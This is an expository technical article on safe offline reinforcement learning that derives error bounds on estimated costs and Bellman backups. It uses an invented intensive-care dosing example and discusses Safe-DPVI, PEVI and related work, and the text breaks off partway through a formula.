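# Error bounds on costs and Bellman backups in safe reinforcement learning

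## What has to be estimated before a policy can be called safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost that represents harm or risk, and seeks the highest total reward that keeps cost within a limit. With exact values for the rewards, costs and effects of each action, an agent could compute the best safe way to act. An agent that learns from limited data has only estimates of these, each off by an unknown amount.

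One remedy is to bound the error. For each action in each situation, the agent computes an interval that very probably contains the true cost and another that very probably contains the true long-run value. It then chooses actions using the highest cost and lowest value in those intervals. Researchers call this pessimism. *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization* (Amani and Yang, 2021) applies it to both quantities in an algorithm named Safe-DPVI. This algorithm builds on PEVI (pessimistic value iteration), which applies pessimism only to values and was introduced in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020).

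### The decision process

Take an agent that recommends a sedative dose in an intensive care unit, once an hour for a day. Jamieson, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, gives intensive-care dosing as a task where learning by trial and error could harm patients. (The figures for it below are invented for illustration.)

The usual model for such a task is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, with a set of states $\mathcal S$ (the patient's readings), a set of actions $\mathcal A$ (the doses) and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode (24). At step $h$, taking action $a$ in state $s$ has an expected reward $R_h(s,a)$ and an expected cost $C_h(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1, and leads to the next state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these quantities depend on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Let the cost here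 be the probability that the patient's breathing becomes dangerously slow within the hour. Amani and Yang used a cost of this form in an experiment where an agent balances a simulated pendulum. The cost of a push is the probability that the pendulum ends up more than 60 degrees from upright.

A policy $\pi$ assigns to every step and state a probability distribution $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ over actions. Its value is the reward it can expect from step $h$ to the end:

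$$V_h^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=h}^{H}R_i(s_i,a_i)\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big].$$

Fixing the action at step $h$ as well gives the action-value $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$. The two are linked by the Bellman backup, which takes any function $f$ of the next state and returns the immediate reward plus the expected value of $f$:

$$(\mathcal T_h f)(s,a)=R_h(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}[f(s')].$$

Backing up $V_{h+1}^\pi$ yields $Q_h^\pi$. An agent with a perfect model could therefore set the value after the last hour to zero, back it up to hour 24, pick the best permitted distribution over doses in each state, and repeat for each earlier hour down to hour 1. It needs only two tables, the costs $C_h(s,a)$, which determine which distributions are permitted, and the backups, which it uses to choose the best of them.

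### Why the averages in the data are not enough

In the offline setting, the agent has neither table, only a dataset of $K$ trajectories. Each trajectory records the state, action, noisy reward and noisy cost at each of $H$ steps. Amani and Yang assume that one fixed "behaviour policy" produced all the trajectories independently. Jin and colleagues let the experimenter choose actions in any way, even in response to earlier results, as long as rewards and next states come from the real process. Under either assumption, the agent cannot try a dose that is missing from the dataset.

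The plug-in rule, which replaces each unknown with its mean in the data and then optimises as if the means were exact, can pick a worse action by chance when data are scarce. Jamieson gives an example with a single step and two actions. One action succeeds half the time and appears 10,000 times in the data. The other succeeds one time in eight and appears once. The first action's average will be very close to 1/2, but the second's will be 1 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, the rule picks the worse action because of one lucky trial. Choosing the larger average introduces a bias even though each average is unbiased. Jin and colleagues call this effect a spurious correlation, because the chosen policy and the estimation error both come from the same data. The problem gets worse over many steps, since the chosen policy may lead to a rarely recorded state whose estimated reward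 is high by accident.

The estimated cost of the chosen action, by contrast, tends to be too low. Suppose the limit on hourly risk is 1 percent, and a strong dose has a true risk of 5 percent but appears only 20 times in the record for patients in a given state. There is about a 36 percent chance ($0.95^{20}$) that none of those 20 cases shows an incident, which would make the estimated risk zero. With ten such doses, each with its own 20 cases, the chance that at least one has an estimated risk of zero is about 99 percent. If strong doses also earn more reward, the plug-in rule will tend to choose one that looks safe.

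Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put this in general form. If an estimate $\hat Q_c$ of long-run cost equals the true $Q_c$ plus noise that averages to zero, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\min_\pi \hat Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big]\le \min_\pi Q_c(s,\pi(s)),$$

so the minimum is too low on average. They also measured the effect. They trained a standard neural-network method, compared its cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes, and found severe underestimation together with frequent breaches of the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, describe the double bias in methods of this family: the update favours overestimated return and underestimated cost. Those methods keep collecting data while they train, so a bad estimate can at least meet contrary evidence.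 For fixed datasets, Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, reported that constraining the plain cost estimate can lead to severe violations in the real environment, and they constrained an upper bound on it instead.

Wu et al. and Lee et al. both give another reason to worry more about errors in cost than in value. Value estimates only have to rank the options correctly, so an error that raises all of them equally does no harm. Cost estimates are compared with a fixed limit, so if every risk estimate is 2 percentage points too low, every dose with a true risk of up to 3 percent passes a 1 percent limit.

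### A limit at every step, or a limit on the total

Amani and Yang impose a per-step limit $\tau$ on the expected cost at every state and step:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}[C_h(s,a)]\le\tau\qquad\text{for all } s \text{ and } h.$$

This limit is stricter than most in the literature, but it still applies to an average. With $\tau$ at 1 percent, a policy may give a dose with a 3 percent risk a quarter of the time if it otherwise gives one with a 0.2 percent risk, because the average risk is 0.9 percent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways of writing a constraint, some of which exclude such mixtures by requiring the cost to stay under the threshold with probability one. Another caps the expected cost at each step but averages over all the states the policy reaches at that step, so a few patients can face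 a high risk if the risk for the rest is low enough. Amani and Yang's limit prevents this because it applies to each state separately.

The more common choice is a total-cost limit $b$:

$$V_c^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}C_h(s_h,a_h)\,\Big|\,s_1=s\Big]\le b.$$

Wachi and colleagues say constraints on total cost are popular because total cost has the same mathematical structure as total reward, so the same tools work on both. Recent research on fixed datasets still starts from these constraints. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the expected total cost over a finite episode. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a discounted total cost alongside a function that labels each state as safe or unsafe.

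A per-step limit of $\tau=b/H$ guarantees the total-cost limit $b$, because each of the $H$ terms in the sum has an expected value of at most $b/H$, whatever state the policy has reached. But a policy can meet the total limit without meeting the per-step one. For example, if $b$ is 0.24 over 24 hours, $\tau$ is 0.01. A policy that takes a risk of 0.2 in one hour and none in the other 23 stays within the total, but its risk in that one hour is twenty times the hourly limit. The per-step limit is therefore sufficient but not necessary, so Amani and Yang overstate the relationship when they write that $\tau=b/H$ "would recover" the total-cost constraint. An agent that only has to meet the total limit may lose reward by obeying the hourly one, because it can't take less risk in quiet hours in order to take more in the hour when a strong dose would help most.

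The per-step limit does have a computational advantage. Because it restricts each state and hour separately, the backward calculation still works, with fewer actions to choose from at each state.

### The two error bounds

Write $\hat C_h(s,a)$ for the cost that the agent estimates from the data. A collection of functions $B_h$ is a safety quantifier if

$$\mathbb P\Big(\big|C_h(s,a)-\hat C_h(s,a)\big|\le B_h(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a,h\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

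The Bellman quantifier does the same job for backups. The agent works backward, so when it comes to step $h$ it already has an estimated value function $\hat V_{h+1}$ for the next step. It wants the true backup $\mathcal T_h\hat V_{h+1}$ and can compute only an approximation from the data, $\hat{\mathcal T}_h\hat V_{h+1}$. Functions $B'_h$ form a Bellman quantifier if

$$\mathbb P\Big(\big|(\hat{\mathcal T}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathcal T_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big|\le B'_h(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a,h\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

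Amani and Yang took this second definition from Jin and colleagues. It concerns the error of one backup of the estimated function $\hat V_{h+1}$. $B'_h$ doesn't include any error that $\hat V_{h+1}$ already contains from later steps, which the proofs add up separately.

The probability in these definitions refers to the dataset. The environment is fixed, and the data are one random draw from the many datasets that the same collection procedure could have produced. In at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of those draws, the bound covers the error in every cell of the table at once. A separate guarantee for each cell would be much weaker. Amani and Yang's pendulum has 50 states, 15 actions and 100 steps, or 75,000 cells. If each cell had its own 95 percent interval, up to 3,750 intervals could miss on average, and a search for low cost and high value tends to select those cells. Jamieson covers all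 the cells at once by dividing $\delta$ among them, which only about doubles the width of each interval for a table of this size.

With $\delta$ at 5 percent, at most one dataset in twenty is misleading enough to break the bound. This does not mean that at most one patient in twenty receives a dose over the limit, because a policy learned from a misleading dataset might exceed the limit hour after hour. When the agent needs both quantifiers to hold, their chances of failure add up to at most $2\delta$, so the joint guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

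The definitions also do not limit how large the bounds can be. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, setting $B_h=1$ everywhere gives a valid safety quantifier for any estimate in that range. But this quantifier is useless, because it cannot rule out a 100 percent risk for any dose. The difficulty is making the bounds narrow while keeping them valid.

Safety itself uses only one side of the cost bound. Suppose the agent accepts a policy because its expected cost meets the limit even at the upper end, $\hat C_h+B_h$. Then at every state and step

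$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}[C_h(s,a)]\le\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}[\hat C_h(s,a)+B_h(s,a)]\le\tau.$$

The safety argument requires only that the true cost is no higher than the upper bound, so the estimate can be far too high. The argument does not use the Bellman quantifier, because an agent that chooses among the accepted policies using very inaccurate value estimates still gets a safe policy, though it performs poorly.

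A guarantee on return needs the other side too. The quantity to control is the suboptimality, $V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\pi}(s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy among those that truly meet the limit. If cost estimates could be too high without restriction, the agent might reject $\pi^*$ and everything close to it, and nobody could say how much reward that would forfeit. The other half of the safety quantifier, $\hat C_h\le C_h+B_h$, prevents this:

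$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^*_h(\cdot\mid s)}[\hat C_h(s,a)+B_h(s,a)]\le\tau+2\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^*_h(\cdot\mid s)}[B_h(s,a)].$$

So the best safe policy can appear to exceed the limit by at most twice the expected width of the bound on its own actions.

### The baseline policy, and another meaning of "safe"

With little data, the upper bounds may exceed $\tau$ for every dose. Amani and Yang therefore assume that the agent starts with a safe baseline policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $\tau_h(s)$ is known and strictly below $\tau$ at every state and step. They suggest a company's current strategy or a very cautious policy with low reward. In the dosing example, the baseline could be a standard low dose with a risk of 0.2 percent. The difference $\tau-\tau_h(s)$, here 0.8 percentage points, is the safety margin, which also appears in the guarantee on return. The behaviour policy, which collected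 the data, can serve as the baseline if it meets the limit, but the baseline can also be a different policy.

A neighbouring line of research uses "baseline" and "safe" differently. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call safety an "overloaded term" and use it for a guarantee about reward. Their baseline $\pi_b$ is the policy that collected the data. A new policy counts as safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected return is no more than a tolerance $\zeta$ below that of $\pi_b$. Their algorithm achieves this by copying the choices of $\pi_b$ wherever the dataset has too few examples of an action. The criterion includes no separate cost. If the clinicians behind the record routinely took risks of 4 percent an hour, a policy that imitated them closely would pass this test while routinely exceeding the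 1 percent limit. A policy that respected the limit might fail the test because its expected return was more than $\zeta$ below the clinicians'.

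## How is an error bound on the cost built from data?

The simplest safety quantifier comes from counting. Suppose clinicians gave dose $a$ to patients in state $s$ at hour $h$ on $n$ occasions and recorded whether each patient's breathing became dangerously slow. The estimate $\hat C_h(s,a)$ is the fraction of those cases in which it did. A concentration inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, so it gives an error bound on this estimate that depends on $n$.

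### Counts and Hoeffding's inequality

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the recorded costs, independent, between 0 and 1, with true mean $C$. Hoeffding's lemma states that $\mathbb E[e^{x(X_i-C)}]\le e^{x^2/8}$ for every number $x$. Multiplying over the $n$ independent costs gives at most $e^{nx^2/8}$ for their sum. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ reaches a level $v$ with probability at most $m/v$) then gives, for any $x>0$,

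$$\mathbb P(\hat C-C\ge t)\le e^{nx^2/8-nxt}.$$

The right side is smallest at $x=4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same holds for errors in the other direction, so the chance of an error of at least $t$ either way is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound for one cell of the table:

$$B=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 20 cases and $\delta$ at 5 percent, $B$ is 0.30, so the bound does not rule out a risk of 30 percent for a dose with no incidents in those 20 cases. Reducing $B$ to 0.01 takes about 18,400 cases.

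Dividing $\delta$ among all $M=|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H$ cells replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2M/\delta)$. For the pendulum's 75,000 cells, a width of one percentage point then requires about 74,600 records per cell.

The derivation treats $n$ as fixed. This is valid if one fixed policy collected all the data, because the number of patients who got a dose at hour $h$ then doesn't depend on what happened to them. But if clinicians stop using a dose after its first incident, the record for that dose always ends on a bad outcome, so $n$ depends on the costs. One fix is to divide $\delta$ again among all the values $n$ could take, which adds $\ln K$ to the logarithm.

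If a pair never appears in the data, $n$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite bound, so the agent instead uses an estimate of 0 and the trivial bound $B=1$. Ten thousand records of a slightly weaker dose would not change this, because the count for each pair includes only records of that exact pair.

### When incidents are rare

Hoeffding's bound has the same width for every action with the same $n$. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, describe this as a drawback, since the average of a quantity that hardly varies can be estimated much more accurately. An incident with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.002 at $p=0.002$, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for a cost between 0 and 1.

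Bernstein's bound makes use of this. If $V$ is the true variance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$C-\hat C\le\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

At $V=1/4$ the first term equals the one-sided Hoeffding bound, and for smaller variances it shrinks with $\sqrt V$. The agent doesn't know $V$, however. Maurer and Pontil therefore bound the true standard deviation in terms of the sample variance $V_n$, and combine the two inequalities to get

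$$C-\hat C\le\sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side comes from the data. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/2$ covers errors in both directions, as a safety quantifier requires. The table gives the resulting widths in percentage points for a single cell at 95 percent confidence, for a dose whose true risk is 0.2 percent.

| Cases | Incidents | Hoeffding | Bernstein, variance known | Bernstein, variance estimated |
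|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 30.4 | 8.9 | 53.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.51 | 1.44 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1.36 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

With 10,000 cases, the dose passes a 1 percent limit under the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives an upper end of 0.43 percent, but not under Hoeffding's, which gives 1.56 percent. If the bound has to cover all 75,000 cells of a table the size of the pendulum's, the upper ends rise to 0.81 percent for empirical Bernstein and 2.9 percent for Hoeffding, so the dose still passes only under empirical Bernstein.

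*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a 2025 textbook, says that having to estimate the variance widens the bound relatively little. That is fair for 10,000 cases, but for 20 cases the last term dominates, and the empirical Bernstein bound is wider than Hoeffding's even though the sample variance is zero. An agent can compute both bounds and keep the smaller, provided that it splits $\delta$ between them.

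### Costs that are linear in known features

In Amani and Yang's main example, a linear MDP, each state and action has a known vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features, and the cost is a weighted sum of them, $C_h(s,a)=\langle\zeta^*_h,\phi(s,a)\rangle$. The agent has only $d$ unknown weights to learn at each step $h$, and all actions share them, so data from one action can help estimate the cost of another.

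It estimates them by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error on the recorded costs plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector. Writing $\phi_k$ and $c_k$ for the features and cost recorded at step $h$ of trajectory $k$, the solution is

$$\hat\zeta_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{k=1}^K\phi_kc_k,\qquad \Lambda_h=\lambda I+\sum_{k=1}^K\phi_k\phi_k^\top.$$

The agent estimates Bellman backups with the same regression but a different target. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ records how well the data cover each direction in feature space. For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top\Lambda_hu=\lambda+\sum_k(u^\top\phi_k)^2$, which is large if many recorded actions have features pointing along $u$.

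To bound the error, let $\varepsilon_k$ be the noise in the $k$-th cost, so that $c_k=\langle\zeta^*_h,\phi_k\rangle+\varepsilon_k$. Substituting this into the solution gives, for any $\phi$,

$$\phi^\top(\hat\zeta_h-\zeta^*_h)=\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_k\phi_k\varepsilon_k-\lambda\,\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\zeta^*_h.$$

The first term is noise. The second is a bias, because the penalty pulls the weights toward zero. With the notation $\|x\|_A=\sqrt{x^\top Ax}$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

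$$|\phi^\top(\hat\zeta_h-\zeta^*_h)|\le\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big(\Big\|\sum_k\phi_k\varepsilon_k\Big\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}+\sqrt\lambda\,\|\zeta^*_h\|\Big).$$

Only the factor outside the bracket depends on the action in question, so a single bound on the bracket covers every state and action at step $h$, and $\delta$ does not need to be divided among them.

The noise term is the harder one, and the standard tool for it is the self-normalised inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. It assumes that the noise is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all dataset sizes at once,

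$$\Big\|\sum_k\phi_k\varepsilon_k\Big\|^2_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le2\sigma^2\ln\frac{\det(\Lambda_h)^{1/2}\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}.$$

"Self-normalised" refers to the matrix $\Lambda_h^{-1}$, which measures the size of the noise and comes from the same data.

The proof is short. An earlier version of the paper, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), sets it out with $\sigma$ scaled to 1. For a fixed vector $x$, consider $\exp(x^\top\sum_k\phi_k\varepsilon_k-\frac12\sum_k(x^\top\phi_k)^2)$. Each new record multiplies this quantity by a factor whose expected value, given everything earlier, is at most 1, so its own expected value never exceeds 1. Averaging over $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with covariance $I/\lambda$ preserves this property, and the average works out to

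$$\Big(\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det(\Lambda_h)}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\Big(\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_k\phi_k\varepsilon_k\Big\|^2_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big).$$

By Markov's inequality, this exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and rearranging gives the inequality above. Applying the same argument at the first dataset size where the bound fails extends the result to all sizes.

The proof does not require independent records. Clinicians may choose the next dose based on earlier incidents, as long as the noise in each new cost averages to zero given the past. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite three earlier papers that contain errors because they overlooked this kind of dependence. For a single action with 20 recorded costs between 0 and 1, their count-based interval has a half-width of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Hoeffding's. Their interval stays valid even if the record stops because of an incident.

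Amani and Yang assume that feature vectors have length at most 1 and that the true weight vector has length at most $\sqrt d$. Replacing the determinant with its largest possible value then leads to their safety quantifier:

$$B_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad\beta=\sigma\sqrt{d\ln\frac{2+2K/\lambda}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda d}.$$

The true weights lie in an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\zeta_h$, and $B_h(s,a)$ is the most that the predicted cost of $(s,a)$ can change when the weights move from the centre to any other point in it. The ellipsoid's axes follow the eigenvectors of $\Lambda_h$, and each half-length is $\beta$ divided by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. For example, with two features, $\lambda=1$, 10,000 records of an action with features $(1,0)$ and four of an action with features $(0,1)$, the eigenvalues are 10,001 and 5, so the half-lengths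 are about $0.01\beta$ and $0.45\beta$. An untried action with features $(0.8,0.6)$ gets a bound of about $0.27\beta$, nearly all of it from the second direction. An untried action with features close to $(1,0)$ gets a narrow bound, which it could not get from a method that only counts how often each action was tried.

### Does the multiplier cover all H steps?

The self-normalised inequality applies to one regression, and the agent runs $H$ of them. A safety quantifier has to hold at every step at once, so the direct route is to use $\delta/H$ at each step. Amani and Yang's logarithm contains a factor of 2 where this would put a factor of $H$, so their formula does not follow from the cited theorem for $H$ above 2. (In their Theorem 2 the formula has an undefined $T$ in place of $K$. If $T$ means the total number of recorded steps, $KH$, the missing factor is there whenever $K\ge\lambda$.)

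The missing division by $H$ usually makes no practical difference. Replacing the determinant with its worst case multiplies $\ln(1/\delta)$ by $d$, when the original inequality needs only a factor of 2. For $d\ge2$, the resulting bound is loose enough to cover the division by $H$ whenever $H\le2^{d/2}$. The pendulum has $H=100$ and $d=750$, so its multiplier is valid as printed. With two features and 100 steps, validity would not follow from this argument, and the agent should include the division. At the pendulum's settings, including it would enlarge the noise part of $\beta$ by only about 11 percent.

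### What the linear bound costs in a plain table

A table of separate cells is itself a linear model. Give each state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others (a "one-hot" vector), so that $d=|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$. Then $\Lambda_h$ is diagonal, its entry for a pair with $N$ visits is $N+\lambda$, and the bound becomes

$$B_h(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N+\lambda}}.$$

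It shrinks at the same rate as the count-based bound, but $\beta$ contains a factor of about $\sqrt d$ that the other lacks. Amani and Yang's pendulum settings ($\delta=0.01$, $\sigma=0.05$, $\lambda=1$, up to 100,000 trajectories) show how much this matters. The noise part of $\beta$ is 5.6 and the penalty part is 27.4, for a total of 33. A pair that appeared in all 100,000 trajectories would have a bound of 0.10, ten times the pendulum's cost limit of 0.01. A count-based bound with the same $\sigma$, covering all 75,000 cells, would be 0.0009. (Amani and Yang used random features of the same dimension, so these figures describe the formula and not their run.)

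The extra width comes from the shape of the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid limits the total squared error of all $d$ weights, which grows with $d$, and allows all of that error to fall on the one weight that matters for the action at hand. The count-based bound limits each weight separately, and covering all $d$ weights widens it only logarithmically in $d$. The penalty part of the ellipsoid bound is even looser. For a pair with 100,000 visits, the actual bias is at most 0.00001, but the Cauchy–Schwarz step replaces it with 0.087.

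For a plain table, the agent should use the count-based bound. The linear bound is worthwhile when a few features describe many actions. With $d=10$ and the other settings unchanged, $\beta$ falls to 3.8, and each record also narrows the bounds of other actions with overlapping features. But if the cost isn't linear in those features, the regression can converge to a wrong cost while $B_h$ keeps shrinking around it.

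The linear bound also ignores differences in variance between actions. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) addresses this by developing a vector version of Bernstein's inequality. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) relaxes the assumption about noise to allow heavier tails.

### Smooth costs and the assumed norm

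Risk may vary smoothly with the dose without being a weighted sum of a few known features. Gaussian process regression handles such cases with a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that sets how strongly an observation at $x$ informs the prediction at $x'$. It returns an estimate $\hat C(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$, which is small near the data. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review bounds of the form

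$$|C(x)-\hat C(x)|\le\Big(\|C\|_k+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det(I+G/\lambda)+2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)s(x),$$

where $G$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of data points. With the kernel $k(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$, this is the self-normalised bound of the linear case again, because $s(x)$ equals $\sqrt\lambda\,\|\phi(x)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$.

The term $\|C\|_k$ is the norm of the cost function $C$ in the space of functions that the kernel generates, and it is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The agent doesn't know $C$, so someone has to supply an upper limit on this norm. This is easy with one-hot features, because $d$ costs between 0 and 1 form a vector of length at most $\sqrt d$. For kernels in general, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to derive a limit from ordinary engineering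 knowledge.

Practitioners have often avoided the problem by guessing the whole multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published implementations of SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries one input at a time and must keep every result above a safety threshold. They tested the value 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10, for which the formula requires a multiplier above 10. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy points. On average, the function left the error band at one or more inputs for 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, although the rate varied enormously between functions. The check included regions far from any data, where a band that is too narrow is most likely to miss the function. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and it tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of the runs.

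Setting the limit on the norm too low causes the same kind of failure. Setting it too high is safe but may leave the agent able to certify almost nothing. *PACSBO* (2024) addresses this trade-off by estimating the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) cites evidence that a fitted function tends to have a smaller norm than the true one, so it deliberately overestimates the norm to obtain a safety guarantee. The kernel can also be wrong. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a kernel from the right family but with the wrong length scale may generate a space that doesn't contain the true function. They propose instead assuming a limit on how fast the function changes, which an engineer can judge more easily.

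### When nobody knows the baseline's cost

Amani and Yang's main theorem takes the baseline's expected cost $\tau_h(s)$ as known. In an appendix they replace this with an estimate from $N$ recorded costs of the baseline at each state and step. Let $\hat\tau_h(s)$ be their average. With high probability it is within $2\sqrt{\ln K/N}$ of the truth. The agent keeps adding records until

$$\hat\tau_h(s)+6\sqrt{\ln K/N}\le\tau.$$

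At that point the true cost is at most $\tau-4\sqrt{\ln K/N}$, so the agent can use $4\sqrt{\ln K/N}$ as a cautious estimate of the safety margin. It follows that $N$ is at least $16\ln K/(\tau-\tau_h(s))^2$. If the error bound holds, the rule must stop by the time $N$ reaches $64\ln K/(\tau-\tau_h(s))^2$. For a margin of 0.1 and $K=100{,}000$, it stops after about 18,000 to 74,000 records.

The rule requires these records for each state at each step, and the number required grows quickly as the margin shrinks. The pendulum's limit is 0.01, so no margin can exceed 0.01 and the rule needs at least 1.8 million records per state and step, but 100,000 trajectories supply at most 100,000. The error probability, $2/K$, also covers only one state at one step. Across the pendulum's 50 states and 100 steps, the probability of at least one failure could be as high as 10 percent.

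Much of this data requirement comes from the inequality. Its constants assume noise with $\sigma=1$, but costs between 0 and 1 need only $\sigma=1/2$, which cuts the number of records needed by a factor of four. Bernstein's bound is tighter when incidents are rare. In the dosing example, it puts the baseline's risk below 0.43 percent, based on 20 incidents in 10,000 records. At a single state and hour, the agent can therefore count on a margin of at least 0.57 percentage points, compared with a true margin of 0.8.

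The appendix requires records of the baseline being used, which the dataset contains if the baseline was also the behaviour policy. If the clinicians followed another policy, the agent can average the upper bounds $\hat C_h+B_h$ over the doses that the baseline would give. When that average is below $\tau$, $\tau$ minus the average is a valid lower estimate of the margin.

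## Why is an error bound on a Bellman backup harder to build?

In the ridge regression for a Bellman backup, the target that takes the place of the recorded cost $c_k$ is

$$y_k=r_k+\hat V_{h+1}(s'_k),$$

the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Values can reach $H$, so this target varies over a wider range than a cost does. The harder problem is where $\hat V_{h+1}$ comes from. A recorded cost is a measurement, whereas the agent computed $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the same trajectories that now supply the next states $s'_k$.

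### When the target depends on the data

Take first a value function $V$ that somebody wrote down before seeing any data. In a linear MDP its backup is linear in the features, because both the rewards and the transition probabilities are. The noise in the $k$-th target is

$$\varepsilon_k(V)=r_k+V(s'_k)-(\mathcal T_hV)(s_k,a_k).$$

It averages to zero given the state and action, and its size is at most $H$. The self-normalised inequality therefore applies with $H$ in place of $\sigma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

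$$\Big\|\sum_k\phi_k\varepsilon_k(V)\Big\|^2_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le H^2\big(2\ln(1/\delta)+d\ln(1+K/\lambda)\big).$$

This argument fails for $\hat V_{h+1}$, because the trajectory that contains $s'_k$ also contains what happened after it. The value of a state that appears often among the recorded next states is therefore estimated from more data. Its error bound is narrower, so a pessimistic agent gives it a higher value. As a result, the average of $\hat V_{h+1}$ over the recorded next states tends to exceed its true expected value.

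Suppose a dataset contains 20 patients who all received the same dose in the same state at hour 23. The dose earns no immediate reward and leads to each of 20 states with equal probability. In the last hour only one dose is available, and it earns a reward of exactly 1 in every state. An agent that knows rewards are free of noise sets $\hat V_{24}$ to 1 in every state it has seen and, being pessimistic, to 0 in the others. Every patient moved to a state in the record, so the estimated backup is 1. The true backup of $\hat V_{24}$ is the fraction of the 20 states that appear in the record, which is 0.64 on average. If $\hat V_{24}$ were a fixed function, Hoeffding's bound of 0.30 would cover the error in at least 95 percent of datasets. Because $\hat V_{24}$ is computed from the same data as the backup, the error exceeds the bound in about 68 percent of datasets.

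The estimate of 1 happens to equal the true value of the dose. But the Bellman quantifier has to bound the error in the backup of $\hat V_{24}$, and 0.30 is not a valid bound on that error.

### A bound for every value function at once

One remedy is to prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every value function the algorithm could produce, so that it holds for $\hat V_{h+1}$ however that function depends on the data. But there are infinitely many such functions, so the agent can't divide $\delta$ among them as it did among the cells of a table.

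It can divide $\delta$ among a finite set of representatives. A set of functions is an $\varepsilon$-cover of a class if, for every function in the class, some member of the set is within $\varepsilon$ of it at every state. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set. For a single number between 0 and 1, the five points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover with $\varepsilon=0.1$. For functions that assign such a number to each of 50 states, the same grid gives $5^{50}$ members, or about $10^{35}$. But error bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of functions they must hold for, and $\ln 5^{50}$ is only about 80. At 95 percent confidence, a Hoeffding bound that holds for all of these members at once is roughly five times as wide as the bound for one function.

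In a linear MDP the number of states may be infinite, so a grid over states is no use. Jin and colleagues instead cover the parameters that determine the value function. Every function PEVI can produce has the form

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\phi(s,a)^\top w-b\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\Big),$$

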